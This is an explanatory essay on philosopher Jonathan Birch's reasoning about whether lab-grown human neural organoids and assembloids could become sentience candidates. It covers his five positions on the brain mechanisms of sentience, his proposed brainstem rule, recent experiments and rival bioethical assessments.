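# Jonathan Birch on whether lab-grown human brain tissue could become sentient

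## What are neural organoids, and how does Birch reason about possible sentience?

A neural organoid is a three-dimensional piece of organised neural tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. Many authors call them "brain organoids". Most model a single region of the brain, and even large ones are only a few millimetres across. Researchers use them to study how the human brain develops and what goes wrong in conditions such as autism, schizophrenia and epilepsy.

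Because the tissue is human and its cells fire and connect as neurons do, people have begun to ask whether it could ever feel anything. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks that present organoids probably feel nothing, that future ones might, and that scientists and regulators should work out beforehand what would justify precautions. He first wrote about the subject with the philosopher Heather Browning in a short commentary, *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle* (2021). He followed it with a longer article, *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2023), in the journal *Molecular Psychology*, and revised it in July 2024. His fullest discussion is chapter 11 of his book, *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), which groups organoids with unresponsive patients, fetuses, invertebrates and AI systems as cases in which nobody can be sure whether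 there is sentience.

### From stem cells to brain tissue

Neural organoids are grown from pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Researchers obtain these cells from early embryos or make them by reprogramming a donor's skin or blood cells. *A framework for neural organoids, assembloids and transplantation studies* (Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods for growing organoids. In the unguided method, researchers leave the cells largely to organise themselves. In the guided method, they add chemical signals that push the cells towards one region, such as the cortex or the spinal cord. Within the first month, they can check the result by measuring which genes the cells have switched on. For example, FOXG1 indicates forebrain, while EN1 indicates midbrain or the front of the hindbrain.

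The cultures then often run for hundreds of days, because human neurons mature in a dish at roughly their natural pace. The result is real human neural tissue, but it is patchy. Cells in the core may die, and Pașca and colleagues warn that researchers often struggle to tell one cortical layer from another.

Most of the organoids in this debate are pieces of cortex with no brainstem attached. The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, and most of it is neocortex, a layered tissue found only in mammals. The thalamus lies deep in the brain and passes signals up to the cortex. The brainstem is the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, and it keeps a person breathing and regulates waking and sleeping. Its top part is the midbrain.

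Researchers invented assembloids because single organoids reveal little about how brain regions communicate, according to *Recreating the human brain*, a 2026 review. An assembloid is two or more organoids, usually modelling different regions, joined so that their cells connect. The 2025 review *Stem cell derived neural organoid approaches for neurological diseases* reports that researchers have joined thalamic and cortical organoids to study how the connection between those regions goes wrong in schizophrenia.

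Researchers also transplant organoids into living animals, usually mice or rats. The resulting animals are called chimeras. The 2026 review *Brain organoids as models of extracellular vesicle–mediated human neural communication* describes how the host supplies the graft with blood, and how the human neurons mature and grow into several regions of the host's brain. In one 2023 experiment, Zheng and colleagues put midbrain organoids into mice whose movement they had impaired with a toxin, and the mice partly recovered. Chimeras raise a different ethical question from organoids in a dish, because the host can already feel. Birch and Browning worry that the host's needs may change without anyone noticing. For example, a cage that keeps an ordinary rat occupied might bore a cognitively enhanced one to the point of agony.

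Birch wants this research to succeed. Scientists who study depression or schizophrenia rely heavily on rats, mice, zebrafish and fruit flies, and Birch doubts that these animals tell us enough about the human conditions. Regulators have for decades asked laboratories to replace animals, reduce their numbers and refine experiments to limit suffering, but the total number of laboratory animals has risen sharply because there are more laboratories. Organoids offer an alternative. Their cells express human genes, and when the donor is a patient, they carry that patient's genetic variants. *Brain Organoid Transplantation*, a 2025 systematic review, also lists fewer ethical problems than animal research as an advantage, though this holds only if the tissue cannot suffer. Birch therefore worries about both too little caution and too much, since overly strict rules could keep scientists working on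 mice, which certainly do suffer.

### What Birch means by sentience

Birch defines a sentient being as "a system with the capacity to have valenced experiences", such as pain and pleasure. A system has experiences if there is something it is like to be that system, and an experience is valenced if it feels good or bad to the one who has it. Sentience in this sense requires neither intelligence nor a sense of self.

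A creature could, at least in principle, be conscious without feeling anything pleasant or unpleasant. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nervous systems had a raw feeling with no content at all, like static on a television screen. A creature with only this feeling would be conscious, but on Birch's definition it would not be sentient unless the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant.

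Birch uses a thought experiment to explain why valence deserves this special place. Suppose one drug turns a patient's agony into an equally intense pleasure, while another leaves the agony as bad as before but makes the patient drowsy. The first drug would transform medicine, while the second would be a minor aid at best. Birch adds that three different ethical traditions give valence a central role. Utilitarians count pleasure and suffering directly. For Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, animals value their own ends through experiences that feel good or bad. Martha Nussbaum holds that only a creature with felt attraction and aversion can suffer injustice. Birch admits that Kant would have rejected all three views, so their agreement is a reason to adopt the definition but doesn't prove it.

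Other bioethicists focus on conscious experience in general. In *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022) recommend that, when there is doubt and a risk of harm, researchers treat organoids as conscious and then ask what kinds of experience they could have. In *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research*, Kreitmair describes a common view that consciousness determines an organoid's moral status, but she objects to basing protection on how much consciousness it has. Browning and Veit (2023) are closer to Birch because they think a conscious organoid could have moral status, "especially" if it had valenced states.

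The best case for the wider category comes from Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*. They argue that if organoids can be conscious at all, experience without valence will probably arrive first, because it is the more primitive form. If welfare consists only of good and bad experiences, an organoid with neutral experience has no welfare to protect. Some philosophers hold instead that neutral experience has moral weight of its own, or that welfare includes more than experience. Conscious organoids could also complicate the law, because many authors in the literature on brain death treat a human body with even minimal signs of consciousness as a living human individual, and someone could try to extend that reasoning to conscious human tissue.

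Under this definition, a laboratory could create a conscious organoid that falls outside Birch's framework. Some scientists, however, use "sentience" to mean only responsiveness to stimuli, as the DishBrain team did when its cultured neurons learned to play a video game. Birch advises against that usage because it disconnects the term from animal ethics and animal law. In Progress Educational Trust's *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids*, the chair of a Nuffield Council on Bioethics working group asks for a shared definition, which suggests the field still lacks one.

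### Five positions worth taking seriously

Nobody knows which brain mechanisms produce sentience, so any policy has to account for rival theories. In 2021 Birch and Browning proposed precautions for any organoid with structures that "any serious and credible theory" regards as sufficient for conscious experience. An obvious question is who decides which theories are serious.

Birch's later answer borrows the idea of a meta-consensus from political theory. Members of a deadlocked parliament may disagree about the best policy and still agree on which options are reasonable and how those options line up from moderate to radical. Birch thinks that scientists who study consciousness could reach the same kind of agreement. He sets out five positions, from the least to the most inclusive:

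- **R1.** Sentience requires brain mechanisms that only primates have, for instance in the granular prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that expanded greatly in primates. Edmund Rolls, who ties consciousness to a sophisticated kind of thought, belongs here.
- **R2.** Sentience requires the mammalian neocortex, so birds and fish lack it. John Eccles gave a special role to large neurons in one layer of that tissue.
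- **R3.** Mammals need the neocortex for sentience, but other animals can manage with different structures that do a similar job. Stanislas Dehaene's global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, fits best here.
- **R4.** Even mammals can have a minimal form of sentience without the neocortex, through mechanisms below it that crucially involve the midbrain. Animals without backbones are not sentient.
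- **R5.** The same as R4, except that structures with a similar function are also enough, such as the central complex in an insect's brain. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein defend this view.

Birch names no one who holds R4 alone. Björn Merker, Jaak Panksepp and Mark Solms defend midbrain-centric theories that leave open the choice between R4 and R5. Antonio Damasio's position is between R3 and R4, since he stresses both the midbrain and parts of the cortex.

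The range still has limits, as the cerebellum shows. This structure at the back and base of the brain contains about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex. Anyone who tried to locate consciousness by counting neurons would pick the cerebellum, and Birch says they would be "completely wrong". There is no evidence that it helps generate experience. The rare people born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling movement but can otherwise develop normal cognitive abilities. The function and connections of neurons evidently matter more than their number.

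Birch excludes theories on which sentience requires language. Some people temporarily lose their language after a brain injury, and once they recover it, they can often vividly describe what they experienced without it. He also excludes the idea that a spinal cord could feel something by itself, and the strong form of integrated information theory, which attributes some experience to any causally integrated system. His standard is the old notion of moral certainty, which means having enough confidence to disregard a view when the practical stakes are grave, and he does not claim to have refuted the views he excludes.

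In proposing this meta-consensus, Birch argues that experts should be able to accept the range, but he offers no survey to show that they do. Also, several of the theories he sorts are about conscious experience in general. Even if Dehaene is right about what makes information conscious, a system with a workspace might not feel anything good or bad. Such a theory can supply a necessary condition for sentience, because sentience requires experience, but showing that the condition is sufficient takes a further argument.

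### Candidates and priorities

To get from the five positions to policy, Birch introduces the term "sentience candidate". A system qualifies when the evidence about it meets two conditions:

- (a) it implies a realistic possibility of sentience that "it would be irresponsible to ignore" in policy decisions that affect the system; and
- (b) it is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare, and to design and assess precautions.

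There must be positive evidence of sentience, but it doesn't have to show that the system is sentient, or even that it probably is. Being unable to rule sentience out is not enough, because given what we know now, that standard would make everything a candidate. Birch acknowledges that the word "irresponsible" involves a value judgement, so science alone cannot decide who or what is a candidate.

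Birch's clearest example of a system that doesn't qualify as possibly sentient is a brain-dead patient. Machines may keep the patient's heart and lungs going, and the spinal cord may still work, but suppose doctors have established beyond doubt that all brainstem function has stopped for good. On R4 and R5, the patient lacks the midbrain activity that could support sentience. On R1 to R3, sentience depends on the cortex, but even if some cortical tissue survives, a human cortex cannot sustain the coordinated activity of a conscious brain once the brainstem has failed. On all five positions, then, the patient is not sentient. This agreement is part of the reason surgeons are allowed to remove organs for transplant from registered donors. Birch observes that serious disputes are about whether the clinical tests have detected an irreversible loss of function, and nobody in court argues that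 the patient might still feel something after such a loss. He later bases his brainstem rule for organoids on the same agreement.

A system can also fail to qualify as a sentience candidate because hardly any evidence exists either way. Birch doesn't call such a system a candidate just in case, since without evidence people would be guessing at which precautions might help. He calls it an "investigation priority" if further research could plausibly change its status and human activity affects it in ways that might call for precautions if it were a candidate. Among animals, he classes adult insects as sentience candidates and insect larvae, spiders and nematode worms as investigation priorities. The next step is to discuss protection for the candidates and to quickly learn more about the investigation priorities.

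Under Framework Principle 2 in the book, anyone whose decisions create risks of suffering for a sentience candidate acts recklessly or negligently if they do not consider which precautions would be proportionate, meaning neither too weak nor too restrictive for the risk. People will reasonably disagree about the answer, but they ought to eventually reach a decision. The duty applies even to people who doubt that the candidate is sentient, so a cook who believes that crabs feel nothing still has to look at the evidence before boiling one alive.

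This is a modest demand. Birch imagines scientists finding evidence that makes microscopic dust mites sentience candidates, and allows that people might deliberate and conclude that no measure to help the mites would be proportionate. Niikawa and colleagues would have scientists treat an organoid as conscious when they are unsure whether it is, whereas Birch would have them ask what its possible sentience requires of them, which could be anything from nothing to a ban.

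## Could today's neural organoids be sentient?

Birch thinks the neural organoids of 2024, when he last revised his article, were not sentience candidates. He considers four reasons for that view: organoids are small, they are tissue and not animals, they lack a brainstem, and they lack a blood supply. He doesn't think the reasons are equally good.

### Reasons for scepticism

Birch rejects the argument that organoids are too small to be sentient. He counts adult insects as sentience candidates, and a bee has about a million neurons. Some organoids already had about that many when he wrote, and researchers hoped to reach 10 million. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (Wood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher figure of tens of millions for typical organoids, and places the most advanced ones above a cockroach and well below an adult mouse. On neuron count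 alone, a large organoid would have a better claim to sentience than a bee. But the cerebellum shows that neuron count is a poor guide to sentience, so growth alone is not a reason for alarm either.

Birch takes the second reason more seriously. Neuroscientists have experimented on small samples of cortex for many years, and nobody has suggested that they might feel something. Anyone who worries about an organoid should therefore be able to say how it differs from those samples. Birch calls this a "legitimate default bias" against sentience, and he would give it up if there were evidence for sentience.

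Some sceptics want more than a default and argue, as Wood and colleagues describe, that it is a fallacy to attribute to a part of an animal what belongs to the whole. On this view, it makes no sense to say that a person's cortex suffers, only that the person does. Taken strictly, the argument would also rule out experience in a complete human brain kept alive and active outside a body. It would be rash to rely on it in that case, so Birch's weaker version seems better.

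The missing brainstem matters most to Birch's case, for the same reason that all five positions agree about brain-dead patients. Theories such as Björn Merker's require midbrain structures, which a lump of cortex lacks. Theories that place experience in the cortex still require a brainstem to switch human tissue on. Birch compares the reticular activating system, the brainstem network that sustains waking, to a computer's power cable, which runs no software itself but is needed for any to run. As far as Birch knows, organoids have no such system and show no sleep-wake cycles.

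Birch finds it interesting that this reverses the usual positions in debates about animals. People who think the midbrain can support experience tend to take seriously the possibility that fish and other animals without a neocortex are sentient, while people who locate consciousness in the neocortex tend to play down that risk. With cortical organoids, a follower of Merker can conclude that a dish of pure cortex gives no grounds for concern. Someone who doubts that fish feel pain, on the grounds that they have no neocortex, needs the power-cable argument to explain why human tissue resembling developing neocortex probably feels nothing.

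That argument is good but not conclusive. It rests on what happens to a human cortex when the brainstem fails, but an organoid never had a brainstem. Its neurons fire together spontaneously. Tissue that developed without a brainstem could conceivably sustain coordinated activity by some other means, though nobody has shown that it can sustain the kind that accompanies waking experience. The argument also doesn't cover preparations that contain midbrain or hindbrain tissue.

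Birch's last reason is that organoids have no active blood flow, which he describes as a basic prerequisite for any cognitive function in a human brain. This reason is the most likely of the four to become outdated, because blood supplies brain cells with oxygen and nutrients, and researchers might deliver these in other ways. Birch himself acknowledged that laboratories might solve the problem by the time his article was published.

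### Early warning signs

Three experiments nevertheless made Birch think that the field could reach sentience sooner than people expected.

In the first, Trujillo and colleagues (2019) grew cortical organoids for ten months, an unusually long time, and recorded their electrical activity every week. According to Birch, the organoids alternated between long quiet periods and short bursts in which the whole network fired together. Over the months, the bursts became stronger and more frequent, and the gaps between them less regular. Olena adds in *Human Cortical Organoids Model Neuronal Networks* that drugs could block the synchronised activity.

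Premature babies' brains show a broadly similar pattern on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. Trujillo's team trained a statistical model to estimate a premature baby's developmental age from features of its EEG. They then gave the model recordings from organoids, which were not in its training data. For organoids older than 25 weeks, the model's age estimates were better than chance and correlated moderately with the true ages.

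This result is easy to overinterpret because, as Birch points out, the model used whatever similarities existed between the two kinds of recording and did not measure how similar they were overall. A model trained to estimate children's ages from their height would also put young trees in roughly the right order of age, because trees grow too. The organoids were also far smaller than a baby's brain and consisted of one type of tissue. Still, Birch calls the result a "wake-up call" because it showed that organoids keep developing when scientists let them, and that their activity changes in some of the ways a human brain's does.

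The second experiment, by Gabriel and colleagues (2021), produced organoids that spontaneously grew a pair of optic vesicles, the structures from which eyes develop in an embryo. Some of the cells responded to light. In an essay for The Wall Street Journal, *When the Brain Cells in the Petri Dish Stare Back*, Birch wrote that the "proto-eyes are what really disturbed me". His worry is understandable, since nobody had designed the organoids to have a source of sensory input. But light-sensitive cells are far from enough for sight, and their response shows only that light triggered a signal, not that anything experienced it.

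Giandomenico and colleagues (2019) provided the corresponding evidence about output. They grew organoids for up to a year at the boundary between liquid and air, and placed some beside a piece of mouse spinal cord with muscle attached. Nerve fibres from the human tissue grew into the spinal cord, and activity in the organoid could make the muscle contract. This shows that the connection worked, but it is not evidence that the organoid was trying to move anything, and the preparation could not sense the result of the movement and correct it.

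Birch concludes from two experiments, discussed later, that scientists may soon be able to give one preparation both senses and muscles. Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford has since gone further on the sensory side. In 2025 it described an assembloid of four organoids that model the sensory neurons, spinal cord, thalamus and cortex, the route by which signals from the skin reach the brain. When the researchers applied capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, to the sensory neurons, activity passed along the chain to the cortical tissue. They also altered a gene that affects people's sensitivity to pain, which changed how well the four parts synchronized their firing.

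In a person, detecting harmful stimuli is separate from feeling pain, so an assembloid that carries pain-related signals to human cortex does not necessarily feel pain. The unpleasantness of pain depends on further brain circuits that this assembloid lacks, and Pașca has said that it does not feel pain. It also has no brainstem, so Birch's main reason for scepticism still applies.

### DishBrain and the learning experiments

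The most famous claim of sentience in a dish was about DishBrain, a system simpler than an organoid. Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company Cortical Labs described it in 2022. It was a flat network of human or mouse cortical neurons on a chip covered with electrodes, connected to a simulation of the video game *Pong*. Signals from some electrodes indicated the ball's position, and the neurons' activity elsewhere on the chip moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable pulse when the paddle hit the ball and irregular stimulation when it missed. The team thought that neurons organise themselves to make their input more predictable, and the rallies did get longer over a session.

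The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Birch quotes the paper's definition of sentience, "responsiveness to sensory stimuli due to adaptive internal processes", and observes that some preparations of human brain tissue are already sentient by that standard. Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected in the same journal in 2023 that the experiment did not support the paper's language, and Kagan's team replied that it had defined its terms.

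The definition does not support the claim in the sense that matters for welfare. In the opening chapter of his book, which includes a micrograph of DishBrain, Birch explains why adaptive responses are weak evidence of feeling. When people pick up a cup, they constantly adjust their grip to get the right amount of friction, but they don't feel these adjustments. Much of what a human brain does with sensory information is unconscious, so neurons in a dish could also adapt to a game unconsciously.

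Learning is still relevant, though, because Birch accepts sophisticated learning, along with attention, working memory and planning, as evidence that can make an animal a sentience candidate. So it matters how sophisticated the newer experiments are. *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) describes one by Yoshiho Ikeuchi's team at the University of Tokyo. The researchers put one, two or three organoids on electrode-covered chips and gave the grouped ones more than two weeks to connect. Then, every day for two weeks, they stimulated two sites 100 times each and recorded the activity elsewhere on the chip.

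The researchers used a machine-learning program to identify, from each recording, which site they had stimulated. At first it was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Its accuracy stayed poor with single organoids and pairs. With three organoids, where the team stimulated two and recorded from the third, the signals became easier to tell apart, and the responses became faster and more stable. Repeated input had evidently changed the network. But the program distinguished the signals, and the experiment didn't require the organoids to use the difference for anything. This is much less than the learning that counts as evidence of sentience in animals.

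In October 2026 the publisher Frontiers reported that three organoids together also did significantly better than one at encoding Braille, and that the scientists aren't sure why (*Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing*, 2026).

Some of this work is commercial. Cortical Labs began selling a computer containing living human neurons in 2025, and the Swiss company FinalSpark rents out remote access to organoids. *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) describes possible uses in artificial intelligence. It lists adaptivity and efficiency among the attractions, and short lifespan, poor reproducibility and ethics among the difficulties. Computing gives people a reason to build organoids that can take in information and act on it, abilities that medical research often doesn't need.

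### Organoids in 2026

Organoids have also become older and more varied. In August 2026 Paola Arlotta's team at Harvard published a study of organoids that it had followed for five years, compared with Trujillo's ten months, and it kept some alive for two more years. Cottier reports in *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains* that their gene activity and mix of cell types changed much as they do in a developing human brain. Chemical tags that scientists use to estimate a person's biological age also built up on the organoids' DNA.

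Organoids have not become small brains as they have aged. Arlotta told Cottier that they lack blood vessels, large-scale architecture and the sensory input a body provides, and that at some point they need "much more" to mature further. She said people consider it "highly, highly, highly unlikely" that organoids are even faintly conscious, but researchers should keep re-examining the question as the tissue becomes more complex.

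The Transmitter's *Polarized cortical organoids mimic brain's regional layout* (2026) describes cortical organoids whose gene activity varies from front to back as it does in a second-trimester fetus. Birch proposes treating human fetuses as sentience candidates from the start of that trimester. This similarity alone doesn't make the organoids candidates too, because they match the fetus in a pattern of gene activity, not in what their circuits can do, and they lack the brainstem and body that a fetus has at that stage.

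Neural organoids still have most of their old limitations. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age—but still have room to grow* (21 October 2026) lists immaturity, inconsistency and the lack of blood vessels as the main ones. Researchers can now include more kinds of cell, such as microglia, the brain's immune cells, but the cores of these pea-sized tissues still die from lack of oxygen and nutrients. According to another article in The Transmitter, neurons in a dish rarely develop the size or electrical properties of neurons in a body.

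Researchers have made some progress on blood vessels. Popular Science's *Biomedical engineers grow whole-brain organoid* reports that Annie Kathuria's team grew cells from separate brain regions together with basic vessels. But Birch's point was about active blood flow, which requires more than vessels.

### Rival assessments

Few researchers think that today's organoids are sentient, but there is more disagreement about how confident to be that they aren't, and about how long that will remain the case.

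*Neural Organoids* (2026), an article in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, rejects three arguments that organoids could be sentient. An argument by analogy with sentient animals fails because cortical organoids have no nociceptors (the nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli), don't integrate the senses and show no behavior. An argument from theories of consciousness fails because most well-supported theories presuppose more differentiated structure than organoids have. The third argument relies on panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. Even if panpsychism were true, nobody could say whether the tiny experiences it implies matter morally.

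The article proposes restricting research only when there is a "non-trivial empirical likelihood" that a type of organoid can have valenced experience. It concludes that no organoids have reached this threshold and that they are unlikely to in the near to medium term. Birch agrees that they have not reached it yet, but the forecast is harder to accept. It relies partly on organoids' limited size, which Birch has good reason to discount, and on their limited blood supply, which laboratories are working to overcome. The point about nociceptors is true of cortical organoids, but Pașca's assembloid already contains sensory neurons that respond to capsaicin.

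Wood and colleagues, by contrast, think scientists have dismissed consciousness in organoids too early, though they limit their case to assembloids and organoids with several regions. Their main argument is that organoids develop largely on their own. Heart organoids start to beat once they mature, so Wood and colleagues want sceptics to explain why brain organoids would develop many of the brain's functions but never consciousness.

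It is a fair challenge to anyone who says that organoids will never be conscious, but much weaker support for the claim that they are conscious now, or that they will become so without additions such as a body, which development may require. Wood and colleagues also suggest that synchronised activity in organoids could be an early form of the broadcasting in global workspace theory. But a workspace makes information available to many specialised systems, such as memory and planning, so neurons that fire together in tissue without those systems are not yet broadcasting in the theory's sense.

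Niikawa and colleagues start from the uncertainty about which theory of consciousness is correct, since organoids might already be conscious according to some theories. The clearest example is integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with Φ (phi), the degree to which a system generates information as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. Wood and colleagues explain that, on this theory, minimal consciousness may not require many neurons or any outside input.

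Birch distinguishes two versions of integrated information theory. The weak version is limited to the claim that human experience depends on a highly integrated zone at the back of the cortex. The strong version implies that even kidney and heart organoids have some experience. Birch excludes the strong version from the theories that should guide policy, and considers it "fair to discuss in the seminar room" but unsupported by evidence.

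A large experiment tested integrated information theory against global workspace theory. According to the Allen Institute's *Landmark experiment sheds new light on the origins of consciousness*, it did not find enough sustained connection at the back of the brain to support integrated information theory, or enough support for global workspace theory's prediction about the front of the brain. The experiment tested human brains, so it cannot refute the claim that the strong version of integrated information theory makes about everything else. But it also did not provide the success in humans that would have been the natural reason to extend the theory to organoids.

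Even someone who accepts the strong version would struggle to use it to show that organoids are sentience candidates. Birch's definition of a candidate requires enough evidence to identify risks to welfare. He notes that the strong version's defenders have not yet offered a theory of valence, and without one they cannot say which treatment would be bad for an organoid.

### Testing without behaviour

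Doctors and animal scientists rely heavily on behaviour to judge sentience. A patient with a severe brain injury may grimace, and British guidance advises clinicians to respond to apparent signs of pain as if they were real. An injured animal may guard its wound. An organoid on its own cannot show such behaviour. If it were sentient, it would be what Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini called an "island of awareness" in 2020, a conscious system that neither receives input from the world nor acts on it. Dreaming comes close to this, which suggests that experience does not need constant sensory input, but a body and a world have already shaped the dreamer's brain.

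Connecting organoids to muscles would make behavioural tests possible, but Birch warns that a negative result would mean little. The organoid might feel something but be unable to coordinate the muscles well enough to show it.

The alternative is to look for signs of sentience in the tissue's activity. Massimini and colleagues developed the perturbational complexity index for patients who cannot respond. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex, record the brain's response with EEG, and calculate how much a computer can compress the recording. In someone who is awake or dreaming, the response spreads widely and differs from place to place, so it compresses poorly and the score is high. In dreamless sleep or under many anaesthetics, the response stays local or looks much the same everywhere, and the score is low.

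Scientists could do something similar with an organoid, since researchers in the Tokyo experiment already stimulated tissue in one place and recorded in another. But they would have trouble interpreting the score, because Massimini's group set its cut-off using people who could say whether they had been conscious, which no organoid can do. *Neural Organoids* also judges existing neural measures unreliable for tissue with so little structure.

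The human evidence may also be flawed. Neuroscience News describes a paper which argues that standard experiments confuse consciousness with information processing in general. In visual masking, for example, a second image stops people from consciously seeing the first, but also disrupts the brain's processing of it. A marker that disappears along with awareness might therefore indicate processing rather than awareness.

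Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene, the leading defender of global workspace theory, published a proposal for testing organoids in the journal *Neuron* on 11 November 2026. Weiler (2026), in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen*, describes it as an experimental framework for investigating whether organoids could acquire intelligence or consciousness. Melloni does not believe present organoids are conscious, but she thinks future ones conceivably could be, and wants scientists to work out the tests now.

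An experience need not feel good or bad, so researchers would need separate evidence to judge whether anything felt good or bad to an organoid that passed. That evidence might come from circuits like those that make pain unpleasant in humans.

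## What would make a neural organoid a sentience candidate?

Birch proposes a condition, the brainstem rule, that researchers could check from an organoid's anatomy and activity without waiting for a reliable test of consciousness. Under this rule, a neural organoid of any size is a sentience candidate if it "develops or innervates" a functioning brainstem, including a midbrain, that controls arousal and produces a sleep-wake cycle. An artificial system that does the same job as the brainstem would also be enough.

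### The argument for the rule

Birch builds the rule on his five reasonable positions about the brain mechanisms of sentience. In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. On all five positions, a human without a functioning brainstem is not sentient.
2. On midbrain-centric theories, such as those of Merker, Panksepp and Solms, mechanisms at the top of the brainstem can support at least a minimal form of sentience without a cortex.
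3. An organoid with a functioning brainstem would plausibly have those mechanisms, so at least one reasonable theory implies that it is probably sentient.
4. It would be irresponsible to ignore that possibility, so the organoid is a sentience candidate.

An organoid could satisfy the rule and feel nothing, because midbrain-centric theories may be false. Some other theory might also give a reason for concern about an organoid that doesn't satisfy the rule, so it could still be a candidate. A laboratory therefore can't use the rule to show that an organoid without a brainstem is safe to experiment on, and would need Birch's separate reasons for scepticism instead.

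The words "develops or innervates" cover two ways of getting a brainstem. An organoid might grow one unprompted, as Gabriel's organoids grew the beginnings of eyes. Or it might send nerve fibres into a brainstem taken from an animal, as Giandomenico's organoids did with a mouse's spinal cord.

Birch includes artificial brainstems because engineers might one day build them for people with brain injuries that are now irreversible. A person with one would clearly be a sentience candidate. A small device that regulates an organoid's activity may arrive much sooner. In the article, the device has to regulate arousal and support sleep-wake cycles. In Birch's book, it must also register and prioritise the body's needs and coordinate responses to them. The longer list is better, because a timer that stimulated a cortical organoid by day and left it alone at night might seem to meet the shorter one.

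The book also describes a clear case in more anatomical detail. The organoid has a reticular activating system and a periaqueductal grey (a midbrain region involved in pain and defensive reactions) that receives input from the cortex. The cortical input is puzzling, because midbrain-centric theories don't require a cortex. Birch leaves it out of the formal statement of the rule, so it is probably best read as part of an example.

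For a system to be a candidate, there must also be enough evidence about it to identify risks to its welfare. Birch argues that tissue could face such risks even without a body to injure, since people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. An organoid might develop the brain's pathways for pain, thirst or cold without their usual inputs, and its surroundings might then activate them unpredictably. Researchers can therefore identify a risk, but designing a precaution would be harder because they would have to know which activity in the tissue to prevent.

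### Earlier and rival thresholds

In 2021, Birch and Browning proposed a broader threshold, under which any organoid with a discernible midbrain, thalamus or cortical subplate would call for precautions. The subplate is a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex, where the first fibres from the thalamus arrive. Different theories of consciousness emphasise different brain regions, and Birch and Browning thought that nobody could decisively rule out any of the main theories. The later rule keeps only the midbrain, and depends on what it does as well as whether it is present.

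The change affects how existing experiments are classified, such as Pașca's four-part assembloid, which models the route from the skin to the brain and includes a thalamic organoid. If that organoid counts as a discernible thalamus, the assembloid displays one of the 2021 warning signs, but it doesn't satisfy the brainstem rule. The newer threshold is easier to defend, because hardly anyone thinks that a piece of thalamus can feel something by itself. But many theories of consciousness concern the cortex and its connections with the thalamus, and Birch leaves room for a comparable threshold for organoids that develop these without offering one.

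The bioethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed what they considered a generous threshold, based on fetal development. They argued that people can be "reasonably confident" that an organoid lacks even rudimentary consciousness until it resembles the brain of a 20-week fetus, and that research on less developed organoids needs no additional regulation.

Birch and Browning do not share their confidence. Research on human fetuses is rightly restricted, so scientists know little about when sentience begins. Stuart Derbyshire and John Bockmann have suggested treating fetuses as potentially sentient from 12 weeks, when the first known fibres from the thalamus reach the subplate. Birch and Browning don't want to use 12 weeks for organoids either. They would rather look for markers of sentience in organoids directly and use the results to improve policy on fetuses.

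The objection to 20 weeks is sound, but it can't rest on uncertainty alone, because Birch relies on equally uncertain estimates when he treats fetuses as sentience candidates from the second trimester. A better reason to reject the comparison is that an organoid might closely resemble the cortex of a 20-week fetus and have nothing else that the fetus has. A fetus's age is a rough guide to what all its brain regions can do because they develop together, inside a body. To learn about fetal sentience from organoids, researchers would first have to establish that a marker indicates sentience, and they could only do that with people or animals.

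### How much the argument supports

Birch hopes that researchers with very different views can "unite behind" the rule, but their agreement is about when sentience is absent. A follower of Dehaene can accept that a person without a brainstem has no experiences and also think that a brainstem without a cortex has none. On that view, the brainstem alone would be, in Birch's comparison, a power cable with no computer. The first step of the argument therefore does not support the third, and for an organoid made only of brainstem tissue, the threshold depends entirely on midbrain-centric theories. A cortical organoid that acquired a brainstem would worry more people because the cortex would then have its power supply, though cortex-centric theorists would still want to know whether it could do the right kind of processing.

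So Birch needs his opponents to admit that midbrain-centric theories are reasonable. In 2021 Birch and Browning wrote that Merker's theory had few proponents and that the evidence for it was "fairly weak". Much of that evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with fluid in place of most of the cerebral hemispheres but have a working brainstem. Merker described such children as awake and responsive, and said that they smiled and laughed, and fussed or cried when something upset them. A sceptic can reply that these reactions might occur without feeling, or that some of the children have remnants of cortex. The evidence still seems good enough for a realistic possibility, which is all the rule requires.

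It is less clear that facts about whole brains carry over to tissue that never belonged to one. Some of the best evidence comes from hemispherotomy, an operation to stop severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut the connections between a large part of the cortex, sometimes a whole hemisphere, and the rest of the brain. The disconnected tissue stays in the skull and keeps its blood supply. In 2025, Michele Colombo, Marcello Massimini and colleagues reported in *PLOS Biology* on EEG recordings of ten awake children before and after the operation. After surgery, the disconnected cortex produced large slow waves like those of deep sleep, while recordings from the other hemisphere looked like wakefulness. The slow waves were still there months or years later.

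This supports the power-cable argument. The disconnected cortex had a blood supply, layers and years of normal development, yet it didn't sustain activity like that of a waking brain. A cortical organoid has none of these advantages. But slow waves are only indirect evidence that awareness is reduced or absent, and the disconnected hemisphere has no way to report whether it is aware. Unlike an organoid, this cortex also developed with a brainstem and may have come to depend on its signals.

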